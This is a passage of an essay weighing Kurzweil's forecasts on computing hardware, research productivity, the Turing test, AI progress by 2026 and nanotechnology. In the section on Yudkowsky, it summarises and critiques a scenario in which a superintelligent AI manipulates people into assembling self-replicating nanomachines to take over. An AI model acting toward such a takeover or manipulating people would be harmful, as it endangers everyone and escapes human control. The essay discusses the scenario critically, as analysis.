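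Comparing the P100 and GB300 on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic shows how much of the progress came from better chips in general. The GB300 is about nine times as fast but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a buyer who needed only 32-bit arithmetic would have gained about 60 percent in performance per dollar over nine years. The comparison is a little unfair to the GB300, because Nvidia gave most of its silicon to other circuits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit performance but notes that AI training usually relies on faster, less precise arithmetic.

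The second source of improvement is specialised circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and use shorter numbers. A multiplier for 32-bit numbers needs roughly sixteen times the circuitry of one for 8-bit numbers, and neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well. Epoch AI finds that specialised circuits are on average about 6 to 13 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones, depending on the format. It credits them with about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared.

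Epoch AI puts the GB300's total gain over the P100 at about 200 times. It weights each operation by its number of bits, so shorter numbers do not count as progress by themselves. Dividing 200 by the ninefold gain in ordinary arithmetic leaves a factor of over twenty for specialisation.

Engineers can repeat only part of this progress. The shortest numbers on the GB300 have four bits, and halving that twice leaves one bit, the minimum. This ceiling is obvious, whereas Modis had to guess at his. Designers may find other ways to specialise, but the chip is already highly specialised.

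Higher spending has contributed the most to the growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose sixteenfold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose fortyfold.

The cost of training a leading AI model has risen 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the doublings in training computation. If budgets stopped growing, the doubling time would increase from about five months to about 20.

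A defender of Kurzweil can point out that users pay for results rather than operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Price-performance measured this way doubles every four or five months, faster than Kurzweil ever claimed for hardware. Better chips, better algorithms and economic forces all contributed. The figures cover only a few years, but they are a strong reason not to forecast AI from hardware alone.

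### How long can spending grow?

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because computing power per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year to sustain even this slower pace.

At the end of 2025, chip sales were running at about $240 billion a year. If they kept growing 1.7-fold a year, they would exceed the current annual output of the American economy in a little over nine years. Spending growth will therefore have to slow well before the mid-2030s, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

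Electricity sets a similar limit. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so construction is not yet a severe obstacle. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030.

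They cannot continue for long after that. The United States uses an average of about 500 gigawatts of electricity. If the largest site's power use doubled every year, the site would need that much in nine years. More efficient chips would delay the problem, but a forecast that extends today's growth in training to 2045 depends on more money and electricity than investors and power companies could supply.

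### Eighteen times the researchers

Chips have also become more expensive to improve. In 2003, Moore put the price of a machine that prints circuits at several million dollars. The Dutch company ASML now charges nearly $400 million for its most advanced model. More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips around 2000, compared with three now.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this trend. (This Jones is the economist Charles Jones.) They began with a simple identity:

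growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male graduates. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

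The exact factor depends on whose research Bloom and colleagues counted. It was 8 with a narrow definition of relevant research and 26 with a broad one. Counting only Intel gave 347, but Intel was a start-up in 1971 with 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth. An extreme adjustment for duplicated work, which halves the growth rate of research effort, still leaves a fourfold increase. Bloom and colleagues admitted that they may have missed some early spending, which would make the rise look too steep. They also assumed that Moore's law had not slowed, and if it had, research productivity fell even further.

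These results count strongly against the law of accelerating returns as an explanation. The extra resources that Kurzweil expected to speed up growth arrived, but the growth rate stayed the same. If each researcher in 2014 had been as productive as one in 1971, transistor density would have doubled every six weeks. Better tools must have helped, since engineers could not have designed a modern chip by hand, but the problems became harder faster than the tools improved.

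Kurzweil has a partial answer, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that adds a constant percentage. One percent of a 2014 chip is vastly more transistors than one percent of a 1971 chip, so researchers were adding far more in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But Kurzweil forecasts exponential growth, so the percentage is the right measure for judging his forecast.

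"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports the same pattern in other fields. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while the growth in yields slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 52. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund applied the method to Germany and China in 2020 and found declines there too.

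Falling research productivity does not stop growth as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. Sustaining Moore's law required about 7 percent more researchers every year. The human population cannot supply researchers at that rate forever, although AI systems that do research might.

### Huebner's innovation counts

The physicist Jonathan Huebner had made a more sweeping claim in 2005. He took about 7,200 important innovations from a published history of science and technology, counted those in each decade and divided each count by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. American patents per head peaked in the 1910s. Huebner fitted a curve to the data and predicted that by 2024 the rate of innovation would be as low as in the Dark Ages.

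Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary. Drexler suggested tracking capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, only some of which had grown exponentially. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now happens inside machines, where people do not notice it.

Dividing by population also produces much of the decline Huebner found. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the rate per person could fall by three quarters while the number of innovations stayed the same. His measure was closer to productivity per person than to the pace of change, and most of those people were not inventors. Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem by counting research effort instead of population.

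Huebner's list shows a slowdown since 1873, while Modis's milestones show an acceleration since the Big Bang. Both depend on what historians chose to record. Nobody seems to have repeated Huebner's count for 2024, so his forecast has not been clearly tested, but it is hard to reconcile with a decade that produced messenger RNA vaccines and modern AI.

### Nordmann's grandmother

*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) compares the changes seen in two lifetimes. Nordmann's grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived until the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change, mainly computers and the contraceptive pill.

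Readers replied with long lists of things he had left out, including medical scanners, satellite navigation and mobile phones. He was also wrong to write that deaths from cancer and stroke had continued almost unabated. The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by more than half since 1970. His comparison shows that people can live through enormous change without computers, but it can't establish whether change is speeding up.

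Nordmann argued more persuasively against applying Moore's law to other fields. The law describes one industry, which spent huge sums to keep it true, but Kurzweil's supporters applied the same curve to biology and brain science, where nobody had shown that it held. Nordmann called this extrapolating an extrapolation. For example, people using brain implants could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020.

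In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Since 2006 the speed had doubled roughly every 2.7 years, compared with every eleven months in the early data. Nordmann was right to distrust the predicted date, but he had expected progress to stall because users had to concentrate so hard on each bit. The new implants avoided this problem by decoding the brain's signals to the mouth while the patient simply tried to speak.

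### Digital, material and biological progress

Richard Jones has long argued that innovation moves at different speeds in different fields. In a review of Becker's book on his blog, Soft Machines, Jones describes the relentless improvement of chips as a kind of nanotechnology that did succeed, through small steps in Taiwanese factories using Dutch tools. Medicine has not improved in the same way, and he stresses that the brain diseases of old age still have no cure.

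| What improved | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Speed of communication through a brain implant | 2006–2023 | 2.7 years |
| Solar cells per dollar | 1975–2024 | 6 years |
| American crop yields | 1960–2015 | About 55 years |
| New drugs per dollar of research | 1950–2010 | Halved every 9 years |

Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar cells had become 99.7 percent cheaper since 1975. This is excellent progress for a physical product, and it partly supports his claim that energy would come to behave like an information technology. He also predicted that solar and wind, which he said were doubling every four years, would supply all the world's energy in about ten years. At the time, they produced roughly 14 percent of the world's electricity. Ten years of growth at that rate would bring them to about 80 percent of today's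 electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

The last row is the most awkward for Kurzweil, because drug companies had better computers, faster DNA sequencing and larger chemical libraries every year while their productivity fell. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but productivity has not grown at anything like the pace of Moore's law since.

Life expectancy has also risen slowly. Official figures show that it was about a year higher in the United States in 2023 than in 2005, although Jones writes that it is lower. Kurzweil claims that scientific progress already gives people back four months of life for every year that passes. Between 2005 and 2019, before the pandemic, American life expectancy rose by about one month a year.

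Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days in the development of what is Kurzweil's favourite medical example. He told Science Friday that Moderna had chosen the vaccine in two days with the help of AI, using simulated trials in place of human ones. The design did take about two days, but Moderna then tested the vaccine on some 30,000 volunteers, and American regulators authorised it eleven months after the design was finished.

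## Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecasts for computers have held up better than his forecasts for nanotechnology and medicine, and of the computer forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 has held up best so far. He expected AI designers to reach that level largely by studying the brain, but they have come close without doing so.

### How Kurzweil arrived at the date

Kurzweil began with the brain's computing power, which he estimated in three ways. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so Moravec put the whole brain at roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second. A model of how people locate sounds needed 10¹¹ calculations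 a second, and the task uses about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which also gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, needed 10⁸ calculations a second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be safe.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but all assume that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the parts that handle the senses and movement. Researchers know much less about the parts that reason. Kurzweil thought an error here would hardly matter, because even a thousandfold underestimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. That is true only if computing improves as fast as he expected. A thousandfold gain requires ten doublings, or seventeen years at the recent doubling time of 1.7 years.

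He then looked for the year when a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A personal computer in 2005 managed about 10⁹, and his chart reached 10¹⁶ in 2025, which required 23 doublings in twenty years. He moved the date up to about 2020 by counting on specialised chips and idle computers connected to the internet. He allowed about another decade for the software, which he expected designers to base largely on detailed models of the brain's regions.

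Supercomputers improved about as fast as Kurzweil predicted, with Japan's K computer passing 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, but the price of computing fell more slowly than he expected. At the end of 2025, that much computing, in eight-bit operations, still cost about $57,000, and at the recent rate it will not fall to $1,000 until about 2035. This fifteen-year delay did little to hold AI back, because companies run their models in data centres that millions of people share.

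### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving. But they argued that a machine as capable as a person needs software that nobody could write without a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially, because understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Each discovery reveals more variation and requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect they called the complexity brake.

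Allen and Greaves argued that better brain scans alone would not produce human-level AI. They pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. They predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether the Singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. A genome that small cannot specify a hundred trillion connections one by one, so it must describe a few patterns that the growing brain repeats many times and then adjusts through learning. He also denied that software improves slowly. Over fifteen years,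 computers had become 43 million times faster at solving one standard planning problem, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

The second point rests on a favourable example. The biologist PZ Myers had already criticised the first in 2010, objecting that a genome is not a program for a brain. It works only inside a cell, through chemical interactions that scientists have barely begun to work out, so even a short genome can be extremely hard to understand.

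Modern AI supports Kurzweil's general idea that a simple design can produce a complicated result by learning. A few hundred lines of code can define a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. One such model, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 800 billion bytes. The model learned those numbers in training, and researchers understand only a little of what they do.

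Allen and Greaves's main premise was wrong for the same reason. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they considered for getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought the third unpromising because the AI programs of 2011 were brittle and failed outside narrow tasks, but AI companies succeeded with something close to it. The complexity brake still looks like a fair description of brain science, which has no working model of most human brain regions, but AI turned out not to need a detailed understanding of the brain.

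### Kapor's bet

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kapor argued that people learn first by living in a body, among other people, and that book learning builds on this experience. Kurzweil expected a machine to acquire its knowledge largely by reading, but Kapor thought a good judge could expose a machine that had only read about life.

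Alan Turing had left the details of his test vague, so the two men spent months negotiating them. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the result. Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with four candidates, one machine and three people, for a total of 24 hours. All four may invent their life stories. The machine has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
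- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking rule is strict enough that the machine would fail it in about 44 percent of trials (28 out of 64) even if the judges ranked all four candidates at random. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the machine must win.

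### The Turing tests so far

In 2014, newspapers reported that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explains that this was not the test in the bet, and that Kurzweil posted his own conversation with the program and found it lacking. In 2005, he had predicted such premature claims and said he would probably help debunk them.

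*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (C. Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first convincing pass. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the person. They analyzed 1,023 games.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best when the researchers told it to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and usually answered in fewer than five words. Judges then picked it over the real person as the human in 73 percent of games. Llama 3.1 scored 56 percent with the same instructions. Without them, GPT-4.5 scored 36 percent and Llama 3.1 scored 38 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, so the judges were not just guessing.

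Most judges made small talk, and only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges did better when they wrote something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, although Kapor had expected a machine to fail on them.

The experiment does not meet the terms of his bet.

| | Kapor's bet | Jones and Bergen |
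|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes, shared between two |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee with both sides represented | Students and paid volunteers |
| Human competitors | Three | One |
| Standard for passing | Fool two judges and match or beat two of the people | Judges do no better than chance |

Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests, expert judges and prizes for correct answers might make the machine's task harder. Changing the language and culture has not yet made it harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model took a Turing test in Finnish, and the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With only 36 games, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability among the judges to spot the machine.

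Nobody appears to have held a Turing test under the bet's rules. In 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85 percent. Kapor could still win merely because AI companies have little commercial reason to train a model to pass. A modern model would have to hide most of what it knows and imitate human slowness and ignorance for hours.

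### Hofstadter changes his mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wondered in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves. Kurzweil answered in 2005 that people do not need to keep the whole brain in mind at once, because they can build models out of smaller models and let computers handle the detail. Hofstadter was not persuaded, and told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that he doubted the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries.

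He was still sceptical in June 2022. In The Economist that month, he described asking GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. The model replied with a date in 2016, and he concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about.

About a year later, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that rivalled people were very far off, and now he feared that they would soon leave humanity behind. He was especially surprised because he had always believed that thinking depends on loops, whereas these networks pass signals in one direction only. (A language model does have a loop of a kind, since it reads each word it has written before it chooses the next.)

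Hofstadter's change of mind cannot show that machines think, because he was reporting his shock rather than a measurement. But he had spent his career on this question and had no stake in Kurzweil being right. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than those of 2026.

### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. He guided the approach, and Claude did more and more of the work towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

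This was the most famous of many results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) and Retraction Watch report that in October OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and that it solved or made progress on 372. In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right. The leading models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

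AI systems are much less reliable at other work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can verify and open-ended ones.

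Whether this counts as human-level depends on which of Kurzweil's standards applies. AI can probably already match an average educated person in written conversation, which was his standard in 2005, though nobody has run a test as strict as his bet. Current models meet his 2026 standard of expert performance in some fields but not others, and 2029 is still three years away. The forecast now looks more likely to be right than wrong, which few people would have said when he first made it in 1999.

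### The right date by another route

A language model starts as a network of simple mathematical units with random settings. In training, it predicts the next word in a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the settings after each mistake. Developers then train it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, rewarding good answers. No stage involves copying a brain. The idea of a network of artificial neurons comes from brain science, but it dates from 1943, and the detailed models of brain regions that Kurzweil was waiting for contributed very little.

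Kurzweil also deserves some credit for predicting how AI would develop. He wrote in 2005 that AI designers would use a mixture of methods, including some "not based on the brain at all", and that machines would educate themselves from the knowledge available online. The second prediction is a good description of how language models learn, and Kapor had specifically doubted that this would work. Kurzweil also admired a translation program that learned from pairs of translated texts without any rules of grammar. But he thought translation required full human understanding, so he expected it to be one of the last skills in which machines would match people, and it turned out to be one of the earlier ones.

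Kurzweil's emphasis on computing power has also held up. At his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a brain would perform about 10²⁵ in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the model that disturbed Hofstadter. The match may be a coincidence, since Kurzweil's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Still, anyone who had ignored the brain models and asked only when companies could afford that much computing would have come close to the right decade.

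Kurzweil's forecast deserves more credit than his argument for it. He was right about supercomputers but about fifteen years too early on cheap hardware, and he relied on a programme of brain research that is far behind schedule and turned out to be unnecessary. His errors on hardware and brain research happened not to matter. That is a reason to trust his date for AI, which people can now check against working systems, but not other dates he reached the same way.

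### Becker's critique and the meaning of "general"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker disputes Kurzweil's belief that the exponential growth of technology will soon transform human life, including his claim that this century will bring 20,000 years of progress. According to Richard Jones's review on Soft Machines, Becker also argues that language models cannot develop into a true artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks people see a mind in a chatbot's answers much as they see Elvis Presley's face in burnt toast.

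People certainly do read minds into simple programs, as ELIZA's users did in the 1960s. But a proof in Lean is correct or incorrect whatever its readers imagine about its author. The best answer to Becker is therefore that ability and consciousness are separate questions. He may be right that nobody is at home in a language model, and no examination or proof can settle that, but Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was about what machines can do. (Kurzweil does believe that people will come to accept such machines as conscious, which is a separate and much less testable prediction.)

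Jones is more positive than Becker about the economic effects of AI, mentioning internet search, advertising and programming. He complains instead that the definition of AGI has become weaker. A decade ago, he writes, anyone discussing AGI would have assumed superintelligence, the ability to pursue goals, and some kind of consciousness. Becker quotes a current Silicon Valley definition, a machine that can reproduce any economically productive human activity, which Jones finds vague and much weaker.

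He is right that the newer definition drops consciousness, and companies with products to sell have an interest in a standard they can claim to have met. But the standard is very hard to meet if the word "any" is taken seriously, because it then covers nursing, plumbing and running a company, and no present system can do all of those. Definitions based on behaviour are also not new. Turing proposed his test in 1950 because he thought the question of whether machines think was too vague to be useful. The complaint doesn't apply to Kurzweil, who used Turing's test from the start and has since raised his standard.

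### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often says that 86 percent of his predictions have come true. The figure comes from his 2010 essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning they came true within a couple of years. He counted only three as wrong.

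Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the book's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020 he repeated the exercise on the book's predictions for 2019 with 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded all 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

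| Who marked the predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Volunteers, for 2009 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' 43 percent is a respectable score for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right, but it is half the score Kurzweil gave himself. Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which lenient and strict markers can judge differently. A commenter on Armstrong's results also pointed out that readers who misunderstand a prediction will usually mark it false, which lowers Kurzweil's score. Forecasters are rarely the best judges of their own forecasts, though, and neither vague wording nor misunderstanding seems enough to account for a 43-point gap.

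More than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were plainly false, and many of these concerned virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room, and fully convincing artificial touch to be widely available. Because so many predictions depended on the same mistaken view of virtual reality, the percentage overstates how many separate errors he made. It also gives a prediction about a trivial gadget the same weight as one about human-level AI.

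Nobody seems to have graded the predictions of Kurzweil's critics in the same way, and fewer of those predictions had dates. Of the three discussed here, Hofstadter has abandoned his, Kapor's stays open until the end of 2029, and Allen and Greaves's runs to the end of the century.

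## Could AI deliver the nanotechnology that people have not?

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before superhuman AI. That order now looks likely to reverse, and many of his admirers expect AI to deliver nanotechnology. Jones examines this hope in *The slow road to digital matter*, an undated essay on Soft Machines that he probably wrote in the winter or spring of 2026.

Jones considers three explanations for the slow progress: scientific politics, practical difficulty, and a mistaken idea of how machines should work at the nanoscale. How much AI could help depends on the explanation.

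### Three explanations for the delay

Drexler's supporters often say that established scientists feared disruption and directed funding to conventional materials science. If this were the only obstacle, AI might well remove it, since a company with capable AI could do the design work without a grant committee's approval. Jones agrees that American scientists treated Drexler unfairly, but he doubts that they could have stopped the work, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a very good way to advance a career.

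Practical difficulty seems to Jones a better explanation. He recalls that many experimenters outside the United States found Drexler's ideas exciting but thought his largely theoretical work underestimated the problems of carrying them out. AI could help with the problems a computer can handle, but Jones does not estimate how many that would be.

His third explanation is that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. Feringa's molecular motors and Seeman's DNA structures, which imitate cells more closely, have at least been built in the laboratory. If the design principles were wrong, Jones writes, "it's not clear that AI will help".

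That conclusion is too pessimistic about AI, though perhaps not about Drexler's machines. If rigid gears and bearings are a mistake, an AI with better simulations and experiments should discover that sooner, and it could then design soft machines instead.

### What the proponents say now

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and former president of the Foresight Institute, makes the political case most strongly. According to Jones's Soft Machines review of Becker's book, Hall blames the scientific establishment for the lack of progress, and Becker quotes him as saying that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have produced Drexler's nanotechnology. Jones again replies that if this were true, laboratories elsewhere would have done it.

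Nobody has tested Hall's claim. A billion dollars a year is nearly 7,000 times what Freitas and Merkle estimated their field received. The Ottawa company's success in placing carbon atoms suggests that steady funding matters. It also supports the practical explanation, because the company needed a new arrangement of the microscope, which money alone would not have produced.

Freitas and Merkle have treated the problem as a long list of technical tasks. In 2008 they published a design for nine molecular tools and 65 reaction sequences for building with diamond. The calculations took about 100,000 processor-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 processors could now complete in about ten hours. Yet eighteen years later experimenters have demonstrated only a few reactions of this kind, on silicon, so the calculations cannot have been the main obstacle.

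Drexler has returned to his 1981 plan to design proteins that would hold reactive molecules in position, as a first step towards more capable machinery. Protein design then proved very difficult for forty years, but Drexler (2024) argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that deep learning had removed this obstacle. He has also launched MSEP.one, free software for designing atomically precise machinery, which *Drexler's Nanotech Software* describes.

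He now claims less than his reputation suggests. In a revised version of the essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that the path from proteins to mature nanotechnology "remains long" and includes several generations of materials and devices. He considers AI pivotal and physical technologies secondary, and tells readers they can largely set nanotechnology aside for now. But he still expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace, and most of the dispute about timing is over whether he is right.

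### Yudkowsky's fast route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, described a much quicker path in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a crude nanofactory, which builds better machinery. The final products are "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements in air, and spread into people's bloodstreams. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

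Critics used to object that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. Yudkowsky points out that they said so less often after AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. This is a fair point against those critics, but folding was only the first difficulty. His scenario still requires a way to get from soft proteins to rigid machinery, and in 2005 Jones could find no concrete proposal for that step.

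Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a partial answer in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ribosomes make proteins, and some proteins help make other materials, including bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that proteins could also build tiny arms for placing atoms, and that these arms could then build better tools. Such an arm probably would not have evolved, because it is useless until it is complete. For example, if an arm needed five new genes and each occurred in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 would have all five.

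This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that cells would already use rigid machinery if it worked, but it does not show that such machinery would work. Bone forms as minerals crystallise around a protein scaffold, and the atoms are not positioned one by one, so bone is weak evidence that an arm could position them that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that at 100 atoms per bit, all the world's books would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. He knew the density was possible because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a successful prediction. Feynman was right about the physics, but after more than sixty years of very rapid miniaturisation, engineers are still about 6,000 times short of his density. That estimate uses the figures Yudkowsky and Soares give for a modern memory card and treats its storage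 element as a cube.

Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could develop such machines, because the task is mostly thinking and testing would not have to take very long. They add that the takeover scenario in their book does not depend on nanotechnology. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky noted that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology from a million failed attempts, because they would cost too much. Developing nanotechnology quickly would therefore require an AI to succeed with very few experiments.

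### titotal's investigation

A computational physicist who writes as titotal compared this scenario with the research record in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Titotal looked through the papers of Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration and questioned Moriarty by email. All the papers were theoretical, and Moriarty's team was the only experimental one.

One typical paper simulated a germanium tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Contact released about 3 electronvolts, so the carbon would bond readily to the surface. Removing the tool without the carbon took about 5 electronvolts, and it was easier to pull the carbon back off the diamond. Two such tools would also fuse if they met, and one could tear hydrogen from another. These would be serious problems in a factory with trillions of tools. The Ottawa tools carry a protective iodine atom until they are needed, which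 may partly solve the problem of tools reacting with each other.

Moriarty explained why his team had failed with diamond. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond is too hard for this, so the researchers had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

titotal argued that AI could not avoid such problems by simulating everything. Nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for more than a few particles, and even the approximations become expensive. With density functional theory in its usual form, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. If a reaction involving 100 atoms took an hour to calculate, Drexler's four-million-atom arm would take

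(4,000,000/100)³ = 6.4 × 10¹³ hours,

or about seven billion years. Designers would never attempt this, because they need quantum calculations only where bonds change and can use simpler models elsewhere.

AI has since weakened the objection about computing time. Neural networks trained on quantum calculations can now predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the calculations themselves, and their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a training set of more than 100 million such calculations. But these networks inherit the errors of the method that produced their training data, and they are least reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike those in the data, such as the strained, half-broken bonds of mechanosynthesis. Researchers therefore still have to check the predictions in a laboratory.

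titotal expected laboratory work to be the lasting bottleneck. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes a similar case, arguing that even a superintelligence would need help from leading laboratories run by people.

Titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, Drexler-style nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been much shorter.

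| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast for molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as reported by Yudkowsky | 1995 | About 2015 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 |
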